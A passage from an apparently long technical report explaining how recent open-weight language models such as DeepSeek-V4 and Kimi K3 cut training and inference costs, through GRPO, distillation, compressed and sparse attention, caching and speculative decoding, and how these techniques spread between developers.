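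In *mHC-lite*, Yang and Gao (2026) object that the leftover error in DeepSeek's method adds up through the layers and that few groups can write the GPU code it needs. They build each matrix as a weighted average of matrices that only reorder the streams, so it is always exactly doubly stochastic. In their tests, this did at least as well as DeepSeek's version and ran faster with ordinary code.

Moonshot used a different method in K3, which it calls attention residuals. Each block of 12 layers can draw selectively on earlier blocks instead of receiving the sum of them all. Nobody has yet compared attention residuals with DeepSeek's method on a large model.

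### Reinforcement learning without a second model

In reinforcement learning, the raw reward for an attempt is a poor guide, because a right answer to an easy question shows little. Training has to compare the reward with what was expected. Older methods trained a second model, often as large as the first, to predict the expected reward.

DeepSeek removed the second model in 2024 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it later used for R1 and V4. The model answers the same question several times, and the software compares the answers with one another. For an answer with reward rᵢ,

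advantage = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 |

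Training makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the others less likely, in proportion to each answer's advantage. A cap limits how far one update can shift the probabilities. If three answers had been right, each correct answer would have had an advantage of only +0.58, so a rare success affects the update more than a common one. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore have to choose questions of suitable difficulty to avoid wasting the compute used to generate the answers.

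GRPO saves memory and compute by not training a separate value model. It still needs several answers to each question, and generating them takes a large part of the compute.

Automatic checks can score mathematics answers and programs, but not essays. For tasks like essay writing, DeepSeek had V4 grade answers against written criteria and used reinforcement learning to train its grading along with its other skills. This requires fewer human ratings. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, although a model that grades answers like its own may overlook the mistakes it tends to make.

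The way a cluster handles interruptions can distort training. DeepSeek's scheduler may stop any job to make room for a more urgent one. If the software restarted unfinished answers from scratch, short answers would be completed more often than long ones, and the model would learn to write shorter answers. DeepSeek therefore saves every token as the model writes it and resumes from the last saved token.

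### Merging specialists into one model

For V3.2, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once. For V4, it trained more than ten specialist models separately, some for different amounts of reasoning, then merged them by on-policy distillation. This distillation used DeepSeek's own models rather than a competitor's.

In this method the general model, the student, writes an answer. At each token, a suitable specialist, the teacher, supplies its own probabilities for every possible next token. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

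difference = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

where p is the student's probability for a token and q the teacher's. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the student gives them 50% each and the teacher 90% and 10%, the difference is 0.51. When the student reaches 80% and 20%, it falls to 0.04, and at 90% and 10% it is zero. Because the student writes the text itself, it gets corrected on the mistakes it actually makes. If it only read the teacher's answers, it would rarely see them.

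When training a student model to match teacher models, many developers compare only the probabilities of the token that the student picked. This uses fewer resources than comparing the probabilities of every possible token, but it is noisier, and DeepSeek found that it often made training unstable. Storing every teacher's probabilities for all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in V4's vocabulary would take too much space. DeepSeek instead saved the 7,168 numbers from each teacher's last layer and recalculated the probabilities when needed, which cut storage by a factor of about 18.

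DeepSeek says on-policy distillation avoids the loss of quality common with two alternatives, reinforcement learning on a mix of tasks and merging the specialists' weights directly, but it doesn't give a side-by-side test. Other developers differ in their choice of method. Moonshot merged nine specialists by on-policy distillation, according to *Kimi K3*, study notes on its report by Diogenes / Oratis. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open-source models, unrelated to Moonshot's despite the name, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters. Its developers combined the weights of five specialists, including ones for search and scientific reasoning, then corrected the result with some fine-tuning. Combining weights takes almost no compute, so if it works nearly as well, DeepSeek's method uses more compute for little gain.

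### How much the techniques save together

The savings from separate experiments can't simply be multiplied. Muon and hyper-connections both help a model learn more from the same text, so each may add less when the other is already in use.

Moonshot says K3's design, together with better data and training methods, makes it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2. *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works* explains this as the improvement in the model for a given amount of compute. Moonshot did not break this gain down by technique in its announcement.

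The two companies' models show similar progress overall. DeepSeek's V4-Flash base model beats V3.2's on 17 of DeepSeek's 24 benchmarks with about a third of the active parameters, but it does worse on some math and coding tests, scoring 57.4 on MATH against V3.2's 60.5. V4-Flash also trained on more than twice as many tokens as V3, and DeepSeek chose them more carefully, so the improvement doesn't come from the new design alone.

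Moonshot released K3 a year after K2. The 2.5-fold improvement over that year is smaller than the fourfold annual improvement that Patel and colleagues cite for the industry, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

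## Which techniques make a trained model cheaper to run?

Mixture of experts makes a model cheaper to train and run, but it doesn't reduce a cost that grows with the length of the text. Agents can accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens over a long task, so developers have focused much of their recent work on long inputs.

### Why long inputs are expensive

In each layer of a model, several attention heads look up earlier tokens in parallel. A head turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query q of the newest token with the key k of every token so far, and mixes their values v in proportion to the match:

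weight of token i = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / sum over all tokens j of exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

output = sum over all tokens i of (weight of token i) × vᵢ

Here d is the length of a key. A text of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons per head, so a text 100 times as long takes 10,000 times as many.

The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so a server keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recalculating them. The server fills this cache while the model reads the input, a phase called prefill. The chip handles many tokens at once during prefill, and its arithmetic speed determines how long it takes. During decoding, the model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip must fetch the active weights and the cache from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

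The cache can be very large. In a common design, each layer stores eight sets of keys and values per token, with 128 numbers in each key and each value and two bytes per number. With 61 layers, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that comes to

61 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes ≈ 250 KB per token

or 250 GB for a million tokens. A single conversation of that length would fill more than three H100s before the server had loaded any weights.

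All users of a server share the model's weights, but each conversation needs its own cache, so the cache limits how many conversations fit in memory. Suppose a server has 500 GB of free memory and each conversation is 100,000 tokens long. At 250 KB per token, 20 conversations fit. At 5 KB per token, roughly what DeepSeek reached in 2026, 1,000 fit, though the chips would probably reach their computing limit before the memory filled up.

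### Smaller entries

In the original 2017 design, every head stores its own keys and values, so a 61-layer model with 56 heads would need 1.75 MB of cache per token. Grouped-query attention, which Google researchers proposed in 2023, lets several heads share one set of keys and values while each keeps its own query. Using eight sets for the 56 heads reduces the cache to a seventh of that size, which is the 250 KB above.

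DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with its V2 model in May 2024. For each token, a layer stores one short list of numbers c, and each head has a learned matrix W that would turn c into that head's key. Rebuilding the keys of every earlier token would be slow, but the model doesn't have to, because

q · (W × c) = (Wᵀ × q) · c

The head converts its query once and compares it directly with the stored lists. It can recover the values in a similar way. In DeepSeek-V3, each layer stores 512 numbers per token for c and 64 for the token's position. At two bytes per number, the 61 layers together store about 70 KB per token.

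### Looking at fewer tokens

In September 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek Sparse Attention as an experiment. It reduces the number of comparisons the attention heads make, which smaller entries don't do. Each token attends to only some of the others (Crouse, 2025, *DeepSeek Debuts Sparse Attention for Faster, More Efficient AI*). A small indexer gives every token a short index key. For each new token, it scores all the earlier index keys and picks the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, and the heads then run normal attention on those alone.

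The indexer still scans the whole text. In DeepSeek-V3.2, it has 64 heads with 128 numbers each, so at a million tokens the scan for one new token takes about

61 layers × 1 million × 64 × 128 × 2 operations ≈ 10¹² FLOP

The model's 37 billion active weights take only about 7 × 10¹⁰. Sparse attention also does not shrink the cache, and it adds the index keys.

DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, shortens the list that the indexer scans. Its compressed sparse attention uses a learned weighted average to merge the entries of every four tokens into one, and the indexer then picks 1,024 of the merged entries. At a million tokens, the indexer scans 250,000 entries instead of a million. Because it also scans in only about half of the layers, it needs about an eighth as many operations as in V3.2, and it does them in 4-bit arithmetic.

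The other layers use heavily compressed attention, which merges 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens become about 7,800 entries, few enough for every head to attend to all of them. Hugging Face's post, *DeepSeek-V4*, argues that different layers need different attention patterns, so using one mechanism everywhere would waste capacity. A compressed sparse layer attends to a small part of the text in detail, while a heavily compressed layer attends to all of it in less detail. Every layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because a token can't attend to the merged entry that will include it.

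The design also makes each entry smaller. One list of 512 numbers serves as both key and value, with 64 of them stored in two bytes and the rest in one. Each entry therefore takes 576 bytes, and an index key adds 68 in the compressed sparse layers. Per token, this gives

(576 + 68) / 4 = 161 bytes in each of about 30 compressed sparse layers

576 / 128 = 4.5 bytes in each of about 31 heavily compressed layers

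The cache totals about 5 KB per token, or 5 GB for a million tokens. This agrees with the claim in DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4*, that the cache is about 2% of the size it would be under grouped-query attention with eight sets.

DeepSeek also estimates that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10% of its cache. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. The savings would be much smaller for short texts. At 10,000 tokens, V3.2's scan takes only about 10¹⁰ FLOP, and most of the arithmetic comes from applying the weights. V4-Pro has a third more active weights than V3.2, so it probably needs more arithmetic per token at that length.

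### Sharing the cache between layers

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, September 2026) describes a 40-layer model with 552 billion parameters, not counting a separate lookup table. DeepSeek dropped heavily compressed attention five months after introducing it, and the new model uses a revised form of compressed sparse attention in which layers share cache entries. The first two layers attend only to the last 128 tokens, and the rest of the lower half forms three groups of six. The first layer of each group creates cache entries and selects the relevant ones, and the other five reuse the entries and the selection. The 20 upper layers all share the entries that the first of them creates, and every fourth layer makes a fresh selection.

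The lower half merges two tokens into one entry and the upper half doesn't merge any, so for each token the cache holds

3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries

Each entry holds 512 four-bit numbers and 32 one-byte scales, which take 288 bytes, plus a 68-byte index key, for a total of 356 bytes. At 2.5 entries per token, that comes to 890 bytes per token, the figure DeepSeek states.

| Design | Cache per token | Cache at 1 million tokens |
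|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for 56 heads (61 layers) | 1.75 MB | 1,750 GB |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 sets (61 layers) | 250 KB | 250 GB |
| Multi-head latent attention, as in DeepSeek-V3 (61 layers) | 70 KB | 70 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (61 layers) | 5 KB | 5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (40 layers) | 0.89 KB | 0.89 GB |

V4.1-Flash also processes most of its input with only half the network. The keys and values for the upper 20 layers come from the output of layer 20, so most input tokens skip those layers during prefill. The model uses 8 billion active parameters per token when processing input and 16 billion when generating output. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) reports that this reduces computation but does not save memory by itself, because each layer would still keep a full-sized cache. The memory saving comes from sharing, merging and 4-bit storage.

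DeepSeek also limited the indexer's work. The first layer in the upper half of the model scans the whole text and sets aside up to 16,384 candidate positions, and later selections in the upper half search only those. DeepSeek estimates that lengthening the text from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the computation per generated token by only a quarter.

V4.1-Flash keeps another 196 billion parameters in a lookup table that DeepSeek calls Engram. The model uses the last two, three or four tokens to find entries in the table. Since the text alone determines which entries it needs, a server can hold the table in ordinary memory, which is cheaper than GPU memory, and fetch the entries ahead of time.

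### Replacing the cache with a fixed-size summary

Linear attention avoids a growing cache altogether. It adds each key and value to a table S whose size never changes, and multiplies the query by the table to look something up:

S ← S + k × vᵀ

output = q × S

The drawback is that entries interfere with one another. Suppose the model stores A under the key (1, 0) and then B under the key (0.6, 0.8). The query (1, 0) should return A but returns A + 0.6 × B. Perpendicular keys don't interfere, but a key of 128 numbers allows only 128 perpendicular directions, and a long text has many more tokens. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (Fu, Wang and Li, 2026) notes that designs with such fixed-size summaries can lose information needed for precise recall.

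Moonshot's Kimi Linear, from October 2025, reduces the interference by removing what the table already returns for a key before writing a new value. In the example, the second key would then return exactly B, but the first would return 0.64 × A + 0.6 × B, so new information partly overwrites old. Kimi Linear therefore keeps latent attention in one layer out of four for exact lookups, which still removes about 75% of the cache. Moonshot reported that a test model with 3 billion active parameters did at least as well as one with full attention and generated output up to about six times as fast on very long texts.

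MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of its M1 model, released in June 2025, but returned to full attention throughout M2 four months later. MiniMax said the mixed design had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but did worse at larger scale on multi-step reasoning problems. The software for running full attention was also more mature. M2 is about half the size of M1, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the attention method. Still, MiniMax had trained and sold a large model with linear attention, so its reversal is stronger evidence than a result from a small test model.

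Fu and colleagues at Peking University propose applying mixture of experts to attention heads. A router assigns each token to 8 of 32 heads, and each head stores only the tokens assigned to it, which shrinks the cache to a quarter of its size. A new token uses 8 heads that each hold a quarter of the text, so it reads 8 × ¼ = 2 entries per token of text instead of 32, with no indexer to scan them. Their models have at most 1.2 billion parameters, and it's unclear whether the method would work on models a thousand times larger.

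### What compression does to recall

DeepSeek-V4-Pro finds information less reliably as texts get longer. In the MRCR test, a model must reproduce a particular one of eight very similar passages in a long conversation. According to Hugging Face's post, V4-Pro scores above 0.82 out of 1 on texts of up to 256,000 tokens but 0.59 at a million. Compression is not necessarily the cause, because models without it also get worse with length. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beats Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic long-context tests, but Google doesn't disclose how Gemini's attention works.

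DeepSeek's own comparison of its base models uses LongBench-V2, a set of about 500 multiple-choice questions on long documents.

| Base model | LongBench-V2 score | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.2 | 37 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.7 | 13 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45.2 | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 | 49 billion |

V4-Flash beat V3.2 with 7% of V3.2's cache, and V4.1-Flash scored half a point higher than V4-Flash on this test with a quarter of V4-Flash's cache. Compression may still have lowered either model's score. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, compared with 32 trillion for V4-Flash, and gave it almost twice as many parameters, which may have made up for a loss from compression. V4.1-Flash gained less over V4-Flash on this test than on most of the general knowledge and coding tests.

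Sparse attention can also improve a model's scores. Fu and colleagues cite an earlier DeepSeek design that scored higher on average than its full-attention counterpart on both general and long-context tests. But the indexer can miss a sentence the model needs, and average scores may hide this. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that selection errors may still harm the model in untested cases.

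### Serving methods for any model

The attention designs above have to be built into a model when it is trained, but a company that runs someone else's open-weight model has other ways to cut costs.

Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, so the chip has less data to fetch from memory. A model with 32 billion weights, all of them used for every token, takes up 64 GB at 16 bits per weight. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so it takes about 19 milliseconds to fetch the weights for each round of new tokens. At four bits per weight, it takes less than 5 milliseconds. The server can generate tokens for many conversations in the same round, so it doesn't have to fetch the weights separately for each one.

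Rounding introduces errors, so DeepSeek and Moonshot train their models to cope with 4-bit weights. DeepSeek also trained V4.1-Flash to cope with a 4-bit cache. Because the chip converts the cached numbers back before using them, DeepSeek could choose a more accurate 4-bit format that chips can't multiply directly. DeepSeek kept eight bits for the most recent 128 tokens, where rounding did more harm.

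Servers also used to waste much of the cache's memory. Because an answer's length isn't known in advance, they reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest possible answer. A 300-token answer in a space reserved for 2,048 tokens used only 15% of it. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere released vLLM, a free program that divides the cache into small blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and assigns them as the text grows. A table records where each block is, as an operating system does for a computer's memory. The same answer then takes 19 blocks, which can hold 304 tokens. The researchers found that earlier systems filled only 20% to 38% of their cache memory with useful data and vLLM handled two to four times as many requests.

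DeepSeek-V4 doesn't fit this scheme, which assumes that all layers store the same kind of entry. In V4, some layers merge four tokens and others merge 128, and the entries for the latest tokens expire. Tokens still waiting to be merged also need space. DeepSeek wrote its own cache manager, with blocks that cover a multiple of 128 tokens. Anyone else who wants to run V4 efficiently needs similar software, so saving this memory takes extra engineering work.

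### Reusing the start of a prompt

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot or the conversation so far. A server can save the cache for that text and reuse it when another request begins the same way. The match has to be exact from the first token, because each cache entry depends on all the tokens before it. For example, putting the current date at the top of the instructions would make the saved entries useless the next day.

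Agents gain the most from reuse. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each of 50 steps, sending the whole text to the model each time. Without reuse, the model reads 2.95 million tokens. With reuse, it reads only the 108,000 new ones, 27 times fewer. The server still has to provide saved entries for the other 2.84 million. If it loaded them from disk at each step, it would move 710 GB at 250 KB per token, or 2.5 GB at 890 bytes. In its release note for V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) points out that charges for reading saved entries often make up a large share of the cost of running agents.

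DeepSeek keeps the long-term entries on disk for at least 72 hours. For V4, it also saved the uncompressed entries for the latest 128 tokens at the end of each prompt and each answer, and these took up almost half of the storage. Recalculating them exactly takes a lot of computation because the entries in each layer depend on 128 tokens in the layer below, so a stack of 20 layers requires reprocessing 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek keeps these entries in memory for only a few minutes. If they are gone when a user returns, the model reprocesses just the last 128 tokens. This makes the result slightly wrong, but DeepSeek calls the effect on quality negligible. The change halves the storage again, to about an eighth of what V4-Flash needed.

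### Guessing several tokens at once

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation without changing the model's answers. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking them takes little longer than producing a single token, because the chip fetches the weights only once.

For each proposed token, let q be the probability that the draft model gave it and p the probability from the large model. The software accepts the token with probability

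min(1, p / q)

and after a rejection draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model had rated too low. Suppose the draft model gives X and Y 50% each, and the large model gives X 40% and Y 60%. The draft model proposes X half the time, and the software accepts it in 80% of those cases, so X comes out 40% of the time. The rejected 10% go to Y, which ends up with 60%. The answers therefore follow exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written them alone.

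If each draft token has an 80% chance of acceptance, five drafts yield on average

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵ ≈ 3.7 tokens

per pass of the large model. The fifth draft survives only a third of the time, so checking it usually wastes arithmetic that another user could have had. DeepSeek's version in V4.1-Flash, DSpark, estimates how likely each draft is to survive and checks fewer of them when the server is busy. DeepSeek trains it after pre-training, in place of the extra prediction layer that it trained together with V4. The method saves time rather than arithmetic, since the large model does some work on tokens that the software then rejects.

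### From cheaper tokens to cheaper tasks

DeepSeek calculated its figures of 27% and 10% from V4's design, for a single token at the end of a million-token text. A customer wants to know what a finished task costs:

cost per solved task = cost of one attempt / share of attempts that succeed

The cost of attempting a task depends on how much the model reads and writes. When DeepSeek raised V4.1-Flash's reasoning effort from level 25 to level 100, the model's score on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, rose from 66.0% to 74.2%, and its answers became roughly 2.5 times as long. If cost is proportional to length, each solved task costs about 2.2 times as much at the higher level. DeepSeek recommends moderate levels for everyday work.

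The program that connects the model to its tools also affects how many tasks it solves. With the same weights and settings, V4.1-Flash solved between 65.5% and 74.2% of the DeepSWE tasks, depending on which of eight such programs DeepSeek used. That difference is as large as the one between the lowest and highest effort levels.

On harder tasks, a cheap model loses some of its cost advantage because it fails more often. In DeepSeek's tests on Terminal-Bench 4.0, V4.1-Flash succeeded 31.2% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 51.8% of the time. At those rates, V4.1-Flash is cheaper per solved task only if each attempt costs less than about 60% of an attempt with Opus 5. It probably costs far less than that, since it has 16 billion active parameters, but the lower cost doesn't help with tasks that only Opus 5 can solve.

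The best evidence that the savings are real is that, from 14 September 2026, DeepSeek sent all requests for V4-Pro to the smaller V4.1-Flash and charged the smaller model's lower rates. DeepSeek claims in its release note that tests by "multiple parties", which it doesn't name, showed V4.1-Flash beating V4-Pro on performance, cost and total running time.

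## How do techniques spread between open and closed developers, and who gains most?

DeepSeek invented only some of the methods that make its V4 models cheap. Its report, *DeepSeek-V4*, credits the Muon optimizer to Keller Jordan's group and to Moonshot. It also cites work by ByteDance on hyper-connections, by Meta on multi-token prediction and by Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, on distillation. Credits like these are the best public evidence that one developer copied another. Dates are weaker evidence because they can only rule copying out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their current flagships, so outsiders can't see most of what they borrow.

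### Muon's route from a contest to DeepSeek-V4

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) released the Muon optimizer as free code and claimed that it let a model learn over 30% more from the same text for less than 3% more running time. Moonshot published its large-scale version in February 2025, four months after Muon's first training-speed record, and used it for Kimi K2 that July. DeepSeek adopted Muon for V4 in April 2026, eighteen months after the record.

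Moonshot's main contribution was a rule for the size of each update. Muon sets every strength in an update to 1, and in a matrix with m rows and n columns the typical entry is then 1/√max(m, n). That is 1/64 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and about 1/85 for a 7,168 × 3,072 one, so the size of the update would depend on the shape of the matrix. Moonshot corrects for this:

update = ρ × √max(m, n) × (matrix with all strengths set to 1)

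The typical entry is now ρ, whatever the shape. Moonshot chose ρ to match the updates that AdamW usually makes, so a lab can keep the settings it tuned for AdamW. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), Moonshot set ρ to 0.2 for Moonlight and Kimi K2, and DeepSeek set it to 0.18 for V4. DeepSeek states in its report that it follows Moonshot here, so the copying is documented. DeepSeek then replaced Moonshot's method of evening out the strengths with its own two-stage formula.

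Anyone can now use either version of Muon in PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks. PyTorch has one setting for Jordan's scaling and another for Moonshot's.

Muon's formula is easy to copy, but the conditions in which it ran efficiently are harder to reproduce. *Dion3* points out that older versions of PyTorch and of NVIDIA's training software happened to divide the weights among chips in a way that suited Muon. Later versions dropped that scheme, so a laboratory that starts today may have to write its own, as DeepSeek did. Developers of other model designs also have to check which weights Muon suits. NVIDIA's researchers found in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that one type of layer in their models still trained better with AdamW.

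### Ideas that began in closed companies

Google researchers published the modern form of mixture of experts in 2017 and simplified it in 2021 with the Switch Transformer, which sends each token to a single expert. Mistral released the first widely used open-weight model of this kind, Mixtral, in December 2023. A month later, DeepSeek described its version, which uses many small experts and a shared one, and it later scaled this design up in V2 and V3. All three developers described their designs in public papers.

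Among the 2026 releases in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of design summaries, every model above 100 billion parameters is a mixture of experts, and the largest model that does not use this design has 33 billion parameters.

Long reasoning spread differently, because OpenAI did not publish its method. When it released o1-preview in September 2024, it reported that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but it hid the model's full reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1's paper described a method, including the rewards, the training stages and the GRPO algorithm. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it did not get that part from OpenAI. But it could learn from o1 that the approach worked and was worth the compute.

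Moonshot released Kimi k1.5, another model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, so neither company could have copied the other's paper. Both found working methods within about four months of o1-preview, which suggests that knowing the result was possible helped them a great deal. The timing doesn't show whether either company also trained on OpenAI's outputs.

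Published training methods spread more cheaply. By July 2026, for example, Cisco was using GRPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model to find security flaws in software, according to Raschka's gallery.

### Open developers copying one another

DeepSeek's attention designs are the clearest case of fast copying among open developers. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses the multi-head latent attention that DeepSeek introduced in May 2024. Kimi K2 also keeps DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers but raises the number of experts per layer from 256 to 384. DeepSeek's later V4-Pro also has 61 layers and 384 experts per layer, though there is no evidence that DeepSeek took the expert count from Moonshot.

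Z.ai switched later and changed more at once. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists Z.ai's GLM-4.7 under grouped-query attention and GLM-5 under both latent attention and DeepSeek Sparse Attention. GLM-5 came out in February 2026, less than five months after DeepSeek released sparse attention as an experiment.

Z.ai then improved the technique it had borrowed. In GLM-5.2, from June 2026, the indexer selects tokens in one layer and the next three layers reuse the selection. Tencent's Hy4-preview reused selections across layers in August, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash in September and Mistral Large 4 in October. DeepSeek may have adopted Z.ai's improvement to its technique, or several teams may have noticed the same waste independently, since neighbouring layers tend to pick similar tokens.

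Moonshot adopted sparse attention without training a new model from scratch. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it replaced the attention in 24 of K3's 93 layers with a version of DeepSeek's design, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. It made the change during post-training, the stage after pre-training. A developer that can retrofit a technique this way can copy it sooner because it doesn't have to wait for its next pre-training run.

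Other developers also copy Moonshot's inventions. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, has 34 layers with the linear attention that Moonshot developed for Kimi Linear and 11 layers with DeepSeek's latent and sparse attention, all joined by DeepSeek's constrained hyper-connections. Moonshot's K3 uses compressed, or "latent", experts that Raschka describes as essentially the same as those in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA had used latent experts since March 2026, and K3 followed in July.

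Developers sometimes adopt a technique after its inventor has given it up. DeepSeek dropped heavily compressed attention in September 2026. In November, Baidu released ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which uses it in 37 of 43 layers. Baidu may have designed the model before DeepSeek's change, or it may have found that the method works well enough. Smaller groups can copy a whole design. For example, the German-English model Soofi S uses NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano architecture unchanged, which let its developers concentrate on the training data.

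### How alike are the leading open-weight models?

Widespread copying could make designs converge, so the table compares six recent models. For most of them, the details on experts and attention come from Raschka's gallery. A dash means that his fact sheets don't give the optimizer or precision.

| Model | Experts per token | Active share | Attention | Optimizer | Precision of expert weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
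| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 of 384, plus 1 shared | 3.1% | compressed in every layer, half of them also sparse | Muon | 4-bit |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16 of 896, plus 2 shared | 3.7% | 69 linear layers, 24 sparse | Muon | 4-bit |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 8 of 384 | 4.1% | 60 layers see only nearby tokens, 10 see all | – | – |
| Meta Muse Spark Open | 8 of 256 | 5.1% | 46 layers see only nearby tokens, 16 see all | – | – |
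| Mistral Large 4 | 4 of 128, plus 1 shared | 5.2% | latent and sparse in all 72 layers | – | – |
| MiniMax's October successor to M3 | 4 of 128, plus 1 shared | 5.4% | MiniMax's own sparse design in all 60 layers | – | trained to tolerate rounding |

The six models are most alike in how they use experts, and each uses between 3% and 5.5% of its weights per token. Amazon's Ergo and Tencent's Hy4 both use 8 of 256 experts plus a shared one, the same numbers as DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. That looks like copying, although powers of two are natural choices and two teams could easily choose the same ones independently.

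The models differ a great deal in attention. Raschka estimates that, with every cached number stored in 16 bits, each extra token of a long text adds about 10 KB to the cache for V4-Pro, 33 KB for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 120 KB for the MiniMax model. Of the 101 designs in his September count, 65 still used grouped-query attention or a close relative, while only 24 used latent attention and six used DeepSeek Sparse Attention. The count includes many small and older models, for which long texts matter less.

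Developers seem to agree on what share of layers should attend to the whole text. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) surveys published designs and finds that the most common share in 2026 is about one layer in four. The share is 24 of 93 layers in Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 16 of 62 in Meta's Muse Spark Open, both 25.8%, and exactly a quarter in the university-led Marin model. In the remaining layers, Moonshot uses linear attention and Meta uses a window of nearby tokens, so the teams probably didn't just copy a layout. The agreement may not last, because in Kimi K3.1 Pro and the MiniMax model no layer attends to every earlier token directly.

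The evidence on optimizers covers too few models to show that developers are converging on one. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all used Muon for large models, but a research model from November 2026 uses a different optimizer, AdamH, with Alibaba's Qwen3 layout and DeepSeek-V4's tokenizer.

DeepSeek and Moonshot also connect layers differently, DeepSeek with constrained hyper-connections and Moonshot with attention residuals. Raschka reports that attention residuals add about 4% to the cost of training and 2% to that of inference. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as ways for a layer to read and write a memory of earlier layers, and introduces a third method based on that idea. In models of 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the new method predicted text better than standard connections and both companies' methods. Tests on such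 small models can't establish which method works best at a trillion parameters, but the study shows academics building on published company designs.

### What is known about closed laboratories

OpenAI's gpt-oss models from August 2025 are the best evidence of its recent practice. The larger one has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion (4.4%) are active. It uses four of 128 experts per token and grouped-query attention, which is limited to nearby tokens in alternate layers. Its expert weights are stored in the same kind of 4-bit format that DeepSeek and Moonshot later used. Several chip and software companies had published that format as an open standard in 2023, so the Chinese companies did not necessarily learn it from OpenAI.

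Almost everything in the design of gpt-oss was already public, which suggests that OpenAI's advantage with the model lay in data, reinforcement learning or engineering rather than architecture. But gpt-oss is a poor guide to OpenAI's flagship models, because the company trained it for public release, had good reason to leave out its best secrets, and has since released several generations of closed models.

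DeepSeek does seem to have learned one detail from OpenAI. In ordinary attention, the weights that a head gives to earlier tokens must add up to 1, even when none of those tokens is useful. V4 adds a learned number z′ to the calculation:

weight of token i = exp(zᵢ) / (sum over all tokens k of exp(zₖ) + exp(z′))

If two earlier tokens both have a score z of 0 and z′ is 3, each gets a weight of 1/(1 + 1 + 20.1), or 4.5%, so the head almost ignores them both. DeepSeek credits this technique to a 2024 academic paper and to 2025 work by OpenAI, and gpt-oss has the same feature.

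xAI's Grok 2.5 is a more direct sample, because xAI sold it as a closed model in 2024 and published the weights a year later. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) lists 115 billion active parameters out of 270 billion, or 43%, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3 from the same year. xAI therefore did not have DeepSeek's fine-grained experts in its 2024 flagship. Google confirmed in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 was a mixture of experts but gave no numbers.

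Open developers used to learn much more from closed companies' published papers. Google published the transformer design that nearly all these models use, as well as work on mixture of experts and grouped-query attention. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to describe the model's architecture, size or training method, citing competition and safety.

People also carry knowledge between laboratories. OpenAI hired Jordan soon after he introduced Muon, but hasn't said whether it uses the optimizer to train its models. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which released the open-weight Inkling in July 2026. Departing employees normally may not take code or documents, but they remember which experiments failed. No public record links a particular technique in an open-weight model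 to someone who brought it from a closed laboratory.

### Copying or independent discovery?

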